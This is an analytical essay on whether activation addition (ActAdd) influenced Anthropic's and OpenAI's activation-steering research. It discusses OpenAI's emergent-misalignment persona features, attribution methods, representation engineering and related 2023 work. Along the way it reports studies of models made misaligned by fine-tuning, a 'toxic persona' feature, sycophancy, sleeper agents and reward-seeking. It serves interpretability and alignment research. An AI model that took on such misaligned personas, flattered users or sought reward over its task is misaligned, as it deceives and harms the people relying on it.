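Subtracting the vector from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, this almost completely removed the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI acknowledged that steered answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly, and wrote that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

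Another experiment helps explain why training on bad advice strengthens the toxic persona. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with the feature, the model became better at predicting the answers in every set of wrong advice and worse on almost every set of correct advice. Activating the feature is therefore one way for a model to fit the wrong answers. Anthropic's preventative steering, announced less than two months later, relies on the same reasoning, because it supplies an unwanted trait during training so that there is less need for training to build the trait into the weights.

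The feature could also give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the feature became more active with only 5 per cent bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose clearly only when bad examples made up a quarter of the health data or three quarters of the code.

### A difference that never became a vector

Wang and colleagues report no experiment in which they steered with a plain difference of activations. They did subtract, but only to decide which features to test. The formula that splits an ActAdd vector into SAE features, applied to these averages, shows how close this comes to a difference vector:

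(mean activation after fine-tuning) − (mean before) = Σ Δ_i d_i + (difference in mean error)

The left side is the difference between two models' mean activations on the same text, whereas CAA would compare one model's activations on two sets of text. The researchers calculated each Δ_i on the right, but they tested one direction at a time instead of adding up all the terms.

OpenAI's researchers may have tried simpler methods before using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In their discussion, they say SAEs let them make progress faster than "simpler representation engineering approaches", a term that usually includes difference vectors. They don't name the approaches or give any results, so readers can't check the comparison.

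Subtraction does work on this problem. In a paper from the same month, which Wang and colleagues describe in their review of related research, Anna Soligo and colleagues took a small misaligned model and subtracted its mean activation on aligned answers from its mean on misaligned ones. Adding the result to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing that direction from several misaligned models made them better behaved. (One of Soligo's coauthors is Edward Turner, who is not the Alex Turner behind ActAdd. OpenAI's summary of its own study recommends models by "Turner et al.", and this also means Edward Turner.)

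So OpenAI didn't need an SAE to control emergent misalignment. The SAE was more useful for explaining it, since researchers could read the texts that activated the toxic persona and recognise a type of character. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell what any of their difference vectors represented from the texts that activated them.

### The assistant feature

Wang and colleagues had studied the features that became more active after training on bad advice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 blog post by Tom Dupré la Tour, looks at the 1,000 that became less active. He steered misaligned models with each of these features to see whether increasing its activity would restore good behaviour. He used the same formula as before, adding the vector at all tokens and fixing the strength at 0.4 times the median length of an activation.

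The feature whose activity had fallen most was the best at repairing the models, bringing both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all of them. The other features that repaired the models all made their answers less coherent.

This feature seems to represent the role of a helpful assistant. It responds to explanatory articles and consumer advice, and it is the most active feature on the token just before the assistant's message. Many of the other repairing features also relate to giving advice or answering questions.

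Subtracting these assistant features from the original GPT-4o often did little to make it malicious. Dupré la Tour concluded that they protect against misalignment, while features like the toxic persona cause it. The comparison is slightly unfair because he chose the assistant features for how well they repaired models, while Wang and colleagues had chosen the toxic ones for how well they corrupted a model.

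A month later, Lu and colleagues published their own direction for the assistant role, which they found in open models by subtracting averages. The two companies arrived at similar ideas using different extraction methods.

### Contrasting answers to the same prompt

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses two weaknesses of model diffing. Model diffing needs a well-behaved model to compare with the misaligned one, and the features that change most aren't necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour.

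Their alternative needs only the misaligned model. They give it a prompt that sometimes leads to a bad answer and sometimes to a good one, and collect one of each. They then estimate how much each feature contributed to the bad answer. In principle they could reset a feature to its average level and measure how much less probable the answer became, but doing this for two million features would take far too long. Instead they use a first-order approximation, called attribution:

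δ_i = −(g · d_i) × ((h − h̄) · d_i)

Here h is the activation at a token of the prompt, and h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g is the rate at which the loss changes with h, and a lower loss means a more probable answer.

Suppose moving one unit along a feature's direction lowers the loss by 0.5, so g · d_i = −0.5, and the activation is 3 units further than average in that direction. Then δ_i = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is the estimated rise in the loss if the feature were reset to its average. A second feature with the same gradient but at its average level would have an attribution of zero, because it could have made the bad answer more likely but didn't in this case.

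The researchers repeat the calculation for the good answer and subtract. With g′ as the gradient for the good answer, the result is

δ_i − δ′_i = −((g − g′) · d_i) × ((h − h̄) · d_i)

They average this over the tokens and over all the pairs, and keep the 100 features with the highest values.

CAA also uses pairs of good and bad answers to one question, but the attribution method makes a different subtraction. Attention carries information only forwards, so the activations on the prompt are the same whichever answer follows, and subtracting them would give zero. On the prompt, the two answers differ only in their gradients, which require the backward passes that ActAdd avoids. Like activation addition, the attribution method contrasts examples, but it extracts its vectors differently.

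Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried it on two models. For the first, which had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, they used 35 pairs of answers. For the second, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, they used 148 pairs. They then steered with each of the 100 features. In both cases, this set contained more features that changed the behaviour than the 100 chosen by difference in activity, and the average effect was larger. They also compared the effects with those of random features, a useful check that the original study doesn't report.

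The same feature came first in both cases. It responds to heated political argument, and the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Steering well-behaved models with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent, presumably percentage points. Surprisingly, one direction produced both malice and excessive agreement, and the researchers did not explain why.

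### Related work in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's alignment blog published two more posts on related questions, written with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Neither post uses steering. The first, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studies models that reason about how they are being graded. Its main method is reading the models' written reasoning. It cites the persona study only to report that it found no such "bad boy" character.

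In the second, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, for example, the grader prefers one style of code and the user prefers another, and the other set reverses these preferences. They then subtract how often one copy uses a style from how often the other does. The title could suggest CAA, but the contrast is between the two models' behaviour, and they add nothing to the activations.

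Two posts can't show that OpenAI has stopped steering models, especially since a company may use a technique internally without publishing anything about it.

### Which steering research OpenAI cites

The citations in the four 2025 texts vary a good deal, although they describe nearly the same injection.

| Text | Cites ActAdd | Cites CAA | Purpose of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, twice | Yes | Adding a vector to activations (ActAdd); making vectors from contrasting examples (both) |
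| OpenAI's summary of that study | No | No | – |
| OpenAI's post on assistant features | No | No | – |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | No | Yes | Activation steering in general |

Wang and colleagues first cite the ActAdd preprint where they explain how they steer, alongside a 2023 Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders. They cite it again in their review of related research, where they write that earlier research on steering vectors and similar interventions "guided our approach for converting SAE latents into causal interventions on model internals". They name ActAdd and CAA as early examples and credit them with showing that a few labelled examples are enough to compute a steering vector.

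This clearly acknowledges that OpenAI's injection step drew on earlier work, though it covers a whole group of papers. The group also includes Zou's paper on representation engineering, Arditi's on refusal, and a 2017 OpenAI study by Alec Radford and colleagues. OpenAI cites the 2017 study as evidence that a single dimension can control the sentiment of a model's text. The reference list does not include Subramani and colleagues, who had named steering vectors.

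Custom may also partly explain why researchers cite earlier steering papers when they add an SAE direction. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a sycophancy paper from outside this group, cites ActAdd and CAA for that operation, though neither method uses a sparse autoencoder. The ActAdd and CAA papers seem to have become standard references for adding any vector to the residual stream.

We can infer even less from the missing citations. Dupré la Tour and Dan Mossing were core contributors to the persona study, so they knew of ActAdd when they cited only CAA in December. The post on assistant features describes its method as identical to the persona study's and refers readers there for details, which is a common way to shorten a blog post.

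In the persona study's acknowledgements, Wang and colleagues thank Jack Lindsey and Evan Hubinger, a coauthor of CAA, for feedback. They also thank Leo Gao for technical advice and infrastructure, and they followed his work on sparse autoencoders when training their own. Turner's group had thanked Gao, an OpenAI employee, for comments on the GPT-2-XL post in May 2023.

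## Did activation addition cause the companies' work?

Wang and colleagues wrote that earlier steering research, including ActAdd, guided how they tested features in GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues wrote that activation capping adapts ActAdd and CAA. If "cause" means only that the 2023 work contributed something, these statements are nearly enough to answer yes for both company papers.

Most people who ask this question want to know whether Anthropic and OpenAI would have steered models this way regardless. That is a different question, because a paper can contribute to later work without being necessary for it. Several groups published ways to steer language models in 2023, so even if ActAdd contributed to the companies' work, they might have done it without ActAdd.

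### The case for influence

The argument for influence has five premises. ActAdd came first, the companies' methods resemble it, their papers cite it, some of the same people worked on both, and company staff knew about it early. All five are true of Anthropic, and all but the shared authors are true of OpenAI. What each one is worth depends on a ratio:

P(the fact, if ActAdd influenced the work) ÷ P(the fact, if it did not)

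When the ratio is close to 1, the fact is hardly evidence at all, however well documented it is.

The earlier publication of activation addition shows at most that it could have influenced the companies' work, and is weak evidence that it did. The GPT-2-XL post appeared in May 2023, eleven months before Anthropic's first published use of a difference vector and about two years before OpenAI's persona study. But any steering paper from 2024 or 2025 would have come after the post, even if no one who worked on the paper had read it. Publication dates are also a poor guide to when a company started work.

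Similarity of method is better evidence, though weaker than it looks, because researchers had been subtracting average activations in image models since 2016. ActAdd pads the shorter prompt with spaces, subtracts position by position, and adds the result only at the front of the user's prompt. Another team would be unlikely to choose that combination by chance, so its reuse would suggest influence, but neither company's papers use it. They mostly add a single vector throughout the text or throughout the answer. The methods therefore share only a general idea, which had other sources. This doesn't rule out influence, since a team that learned from ActAdd might well have dropped its awkward details.

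Citing ActAdd became weaker evidence of influence as it turned into a standard reference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 per cent of the steering papers it influenced cite it, and so do 70 per cent of those it didn't influence. A citation then raises the odds of influence by only about a third (0.95 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.36). Words such as "guided" and "adapts" are stronger evidence, because authors rarely use them about papers they cite only to fill out a literature review. However, both papers also credited work other than ActAdd.

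Shared authors are the best evidence in Anthropic's case. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code for ActAdd and then led the sleeper-agent project, which subtracted the activations for a single pair of answers. The first project probably influenced the second. But the method may also have come from contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022. It finds a direction for truth by comparing activations on statements with opposite truth values, and the sleeper-agent project used a similar pair, a question followed by "yes" and then by "no". CAA is a second link, since Rimsky wrote it with Turner, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and others. This evidence doesn't apply to OpenAI, whose steering papers share no author with ActAdd.

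The remaining possible link is early contact. Turner's group thanked Chris Olah and three other company researchers for comments on the May post, so those four could have passed the idea on. But Olah could also have heard about steering elsewhere. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which came out only weeks after the post, Li, Patel and colleagues also thank him for helpful discussions. His early contact with Turner's group therefore can't show which of the two methods influenced him, if either did.

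### What other groups published in 2023

Two more papers on steering followed in October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). All three papers could support the view that the companies would have done their work without ActAdd, but some are more independent of ActAdd than others.

| Paper | Extraction | Cites Turner's group? | Do its authors call it independent? |
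|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, June | Probes choose parts of the model; then mean on true answers minus mean on false ones | Yes, the May post | No, but Turner's group does |
| Zou and colleagues, October | Main direction among many differences, or the difference for a single input | Yes, the preprint and earlier posts | No, they say they build on such work |
| Marks and Tegmark, October | Mean on true statements minus mean on false ones | Not in the first version | No |

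Li and colleagues wanted to make LLaMA-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes trained on the model's activations were about 40 percentage points better at picking out true answers than the model was at giving them, so the model seemed to contain information it wasn't using.

They trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, and kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. They then compared directions for these heads, using a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. The score rose from 30.5 per cent to 31.2 with random directions, 34.8 with the probes' own directions and 42.3 with the difference of means, so they used the difference of means in their other experiments. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score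 rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

The method shifts each chosen head's output at every token the model writes. Together, the shifts in one layer amount to adding one constant vector to the residual stream:

v = α Σ Q_h σ_h θ_h

Here θ_h is the direction for head h, σ_h is how widely activations vary along it, Q_h is the matrix that maps the head's output into the residual stream, and α is the strength. Inference-time intervention therefore adds a difference of means to the residual stream throughout an answer. In that respect, it is closer to Anthropic's work with persona vectors than ActAdd is.

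Turner and colleagues state that inference-time intervention was developed independently of their method. That is believable, partly because the statement gives up credit they might have claimed, and partly because a few weeks is very little time to conceive, run and write up so many experiments. "Inference-Time Intervention" cites the May post as an example of steering with hand-selected vectors, but it also links to an edited Llama 2 model. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so the citation could have been added in a revision. The paper traces the idea of changing activations to the Plug and Play Language Model, and the idea of reading truth from activations to contrast-consistent search. Turner and colleagues also came to see the two methods as more alike. The arXiv version of their paper classifies inference-time intervention separately from ActAdd, but the ICLR version puts both under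 "differences between prompt pairs".

Representation engineering can't be independent in the same way. In the current version of their paper, Zou and colleagues describe ActAdd as the culmination of a series of blog posts, cite Rimsky's early posts on sycophancy, and write that they are "building on this line of work". Their senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had argued with Turner's group about related work under the May post, so he knew about activation addition five months before his team's paper. But he had also written in that argument that he had seen a good number of papers over the previous year that used this sort of arithmetic for steering. If so, he would have known the general idea without the post.

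The extraction step in representation engineering often gives nearly the same direction as a difference of means, though the procedure looks different. For a behaviour such as honesty, the researchers run the model with an instruction that calls for the behaviour and with one that doesn't, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then reverse the sign of every second difference and use principal component analysis to find the direction of greatest variation.

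The reversal matters because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average. Suppose four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1), where the first number reflects honesty and the second reflects an accident of wording. Their average is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves only variation in the second number, so the analysis would find the direction of the accidental wording. Reversing the sign of every other difference instead gives (−3, −1), (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (3, −1). These average to zero and vary most along the first number, so the analysis gives (1, 0), the same direction as the plain average that CAA would use. The two methods give different directions when the accidental differences are larger than the shared one.

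Zou and colleagues also tried a "contrast vector", which is closer to ActAdd. They ran each new input under two opposing prompts and used the difference in activations for that input alone. This controlled models much better than a fixed vector did, but it requires extra runs for every input, which ActAdd avoids.

Marks and Tegmark asked whether LLaMA-13B represents the truth of simple statements, such as one that places Zagreb in Japan. They subtracted the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones, and called this an "optimization-free" technique. The phrase is very close to the claim Turner's group had made in May, but the paper's first version doesn't cite that group, and it takes the method's name, mass-mean probing, from Li and colleagues.

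They also explained why a difference of means can be a better vector to add than the direction found by a trained probe. Suppose that truth moves an activation by 1 along (1, 0), forwards if the statement is true and backwards if it is false. An unrelated property moves it by 5 either way along (0.6, 0.8). True statements then lie at (4, 4) and (−2, −4), and false ones at (2, 4) and (−4, −4). The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. A probe trained to separate the groups would find (0.8, −0.6), because the unrelated property has no effect in that direction. This probe classifies all four points correctly, but its direction is the wrong one to add. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement at (2, 4) gives (4, 4), where a true one lies, while moving it along the probe's direction takes it to a point where no statement in the data lies.

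The steering results fit this account. Marks and Tegmark took true statements, subtracted a multiple of each direction from the activations at the last word and full stop, and measured the model's probability of "false" minus its probability of "true". This value was −0.55 without steering. It rose to 0.18 with a probe's direction and to 0.79 with the difference of means, both computed from the same training statements.

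Without ActAdd, the field would also have lost whatever ActAdd gave to representation engineering, and probably CAA itself. That leaves the work on truthfulness, where the second paper took its central step from the first. So the three papers contain only one clearly independent line of research. Some company work connects directly to that line. Lu and colleagues cite *The Geometry of Truth* when they subtract averages to get the assistant axis, and the method can be traced from there to inference-time intervention without going through ActAdd.

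Feature steering depends even less on the 2023 literature. Once researchers have trained a sparse autoencoder, an obvious way to find out what a feature does is to change it and watch the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave this as their reason for steering Claude.

Of the companies' work, concept injection would be the hardest to derive from the research on truthfulness. Lindsey made some of his vectors from a single pair of prompts, with no labelled dataset, and he cites ActAdd and representation engineering for the technique. Without ActAdd, he could have modelled his method on mean-centring or Zou's contrast vectors, if those had still appeared in the same form. On this evidence, the companies' work would probably have come months later at most without ActAdd, with a longer delay for work like Lindsey's than for feature steering.

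### Two teams looking for the same features

A later case shows that separate teams can quickly converge on similar work. In May 2025, participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, mentored by Jack Lindsey, began looking for the features behind emergent misalignment. They stopped when they learned that OpenAI was doing similar work in the persona study by Wang and colleagues, and later published what they had as *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025).

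The Fellows used small Llama and Qwen models instead of GPT-4o. They fine-tuned each on bad medical advice, then subtracted the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's at the token just before the answer. They compared this difference, Δ, with the direction d_i of each of 131,072 features by cosine similarity:

s_i = (Δ · d_i) ÷ (‖Δ‖ ‖d_i‖)

They steered with the 200 features with the highest values to see which ones changed the model's answers to 32 multiple-choice questions. In Llama, the ten they judged most relevant had similarities to Δ between 0.079 and 0.134. Even the highest accounts for less than 2 per cent of the squared length of Δ (0.134² ≈ 0.018), so no single feature explains much of what fine-tuning changed. One of the ten, much like OpenAI's toxic persona feature, responded to prompts that ask a chatbot to play an evil character with no restrictions. Removing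 the ten features from a single layer cut the rate of misaligned answers considerably, though not to zero.

Wang and colleagues had averaged feature activity over whole prompts and used a far larger autoencoder, so the two teams found similar characters by somewhat different methods. The example is imperfect, though. Wang and colleagues thank Lindsey for feedback, so he may have seen their results before publication, and the Fellows describe their post partly as a replication. The Fellows were also not entirely outsiders, since Anthropic runs their programme.

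Both teams could draw on sparse autoencoders and Betley's discovery of emergent misalignment, and steering was already an accepted way to test a feature, partly because of ActAdd. The episode therefore supports the view that similar discoveries follow once the necessary methods and findings are available, but it can't show that ActAdd was dispensable. Inference-time intervention is the closer parallel for 2023.

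The Fellows' decision to stop also suggests that the published record understates how often separate teams work on the same idea. Teams usually stop when they learn that someone else has published first, and many never post their results. Other people may have been subtracting activations in language models in the spring of 2023 and stopped when the GPT-2-XL post came out.

### What interested parties say

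After Golden Gate Claude went viral, Turner wrote that he deserved credit for having foreseen how important activation engineering would become. In January 2023, when he had seen the cheese vector work on only a few mazes, he had put a 60 per cent probability on the technique being a big deal for language models. He has an obvious stake in the method's reputation and in his own as a forecaster. But he is claiming to have predicted the companies' work, which doesn't show that he influenced it. If anything, others were likely to find the idea too, since its promise was visible after a few mazes.

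His group's papers are more direct about other researchers. In the ICLR text, Turner and colleagues write that representation engineering "also followed our work". "Followed" may mean only that it came later, though Zou's own wording supports reading it as a claim of influence. Hendrycks had questioned how new activation addition was, and his team then introduced a rival name for much the same field, so an acknowledgement from them is stronger evidence than one from Turner's friends.

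MATS competes for applicants, mentors and funding, so it has an interest in its alumni's success. Its figures on where former participants work are evidence about careers, but they would be the same whether Anthropic had learned to steer from ActAdd or from the Harvard paper. Turner's interests overlap with the programme's because he later mentored there. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which he supervised in the winter 2024 programme, trains steering vectors to change a model's later activations as much as possible, without choosing a behaviour in advance.

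LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess posts from an earlier year, is even less suited to this question. A high ranking would show that the forum's readers still value a post, but many of those readers know its authors, and few could know what happened inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

Company researchers are best placed to know whether ActAdd led to their work, but none appears to have said in print that a project began because of it, or that it would have gone ahead without it. They also have reasons to understate or overstate its influence, since their employer benefits when its work looks original and they gain goodwill by citing generously. This may be why the technical papers credit outside steering research and the public announcements mostly don't.

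### What would settle it

Dated internal records would be the most useful evidence of whether ActAdd contributed. If someone at Anthropic had added a difference vector to a language model before 13 May 2023, the company's steering did not begin with ActAdd. If the first such experiments date from that summer and use single pairs of short prompts, with the vector added at the front of the input, influence would be very hard to deny. Code could also show influence, since a function copied from the ActAdd repository would carry over arbitrary details that the published methods lack.

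Someone could ask the people who did the work, such as Jack Lindsey and Andy Jones for Claude 3 Sonnet and Tom Dupré la Tour for GPT-4o, what they had read when they first added a vector to a model. It would be best to ask them separately, and without mentioning ActAdd first, because people easily misremember a famous paper as the source of an idea.

It is harder to establish whether ActAdd was necessary, because no document records what would have happened without it, but evidence about the alternatives would help. Notes from Anthropic's interpretability team could show that it planned to change feature values before any of its members had read about steering vectors, in which case ActAdd was not necessary for Golden Gate Claude. For persona vectors, an early draft or a first version of the code might show whether the Fellows began from CAA, from Arditi's work on refusal, or from the difference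 of means that Li's group had used for truthfulness.
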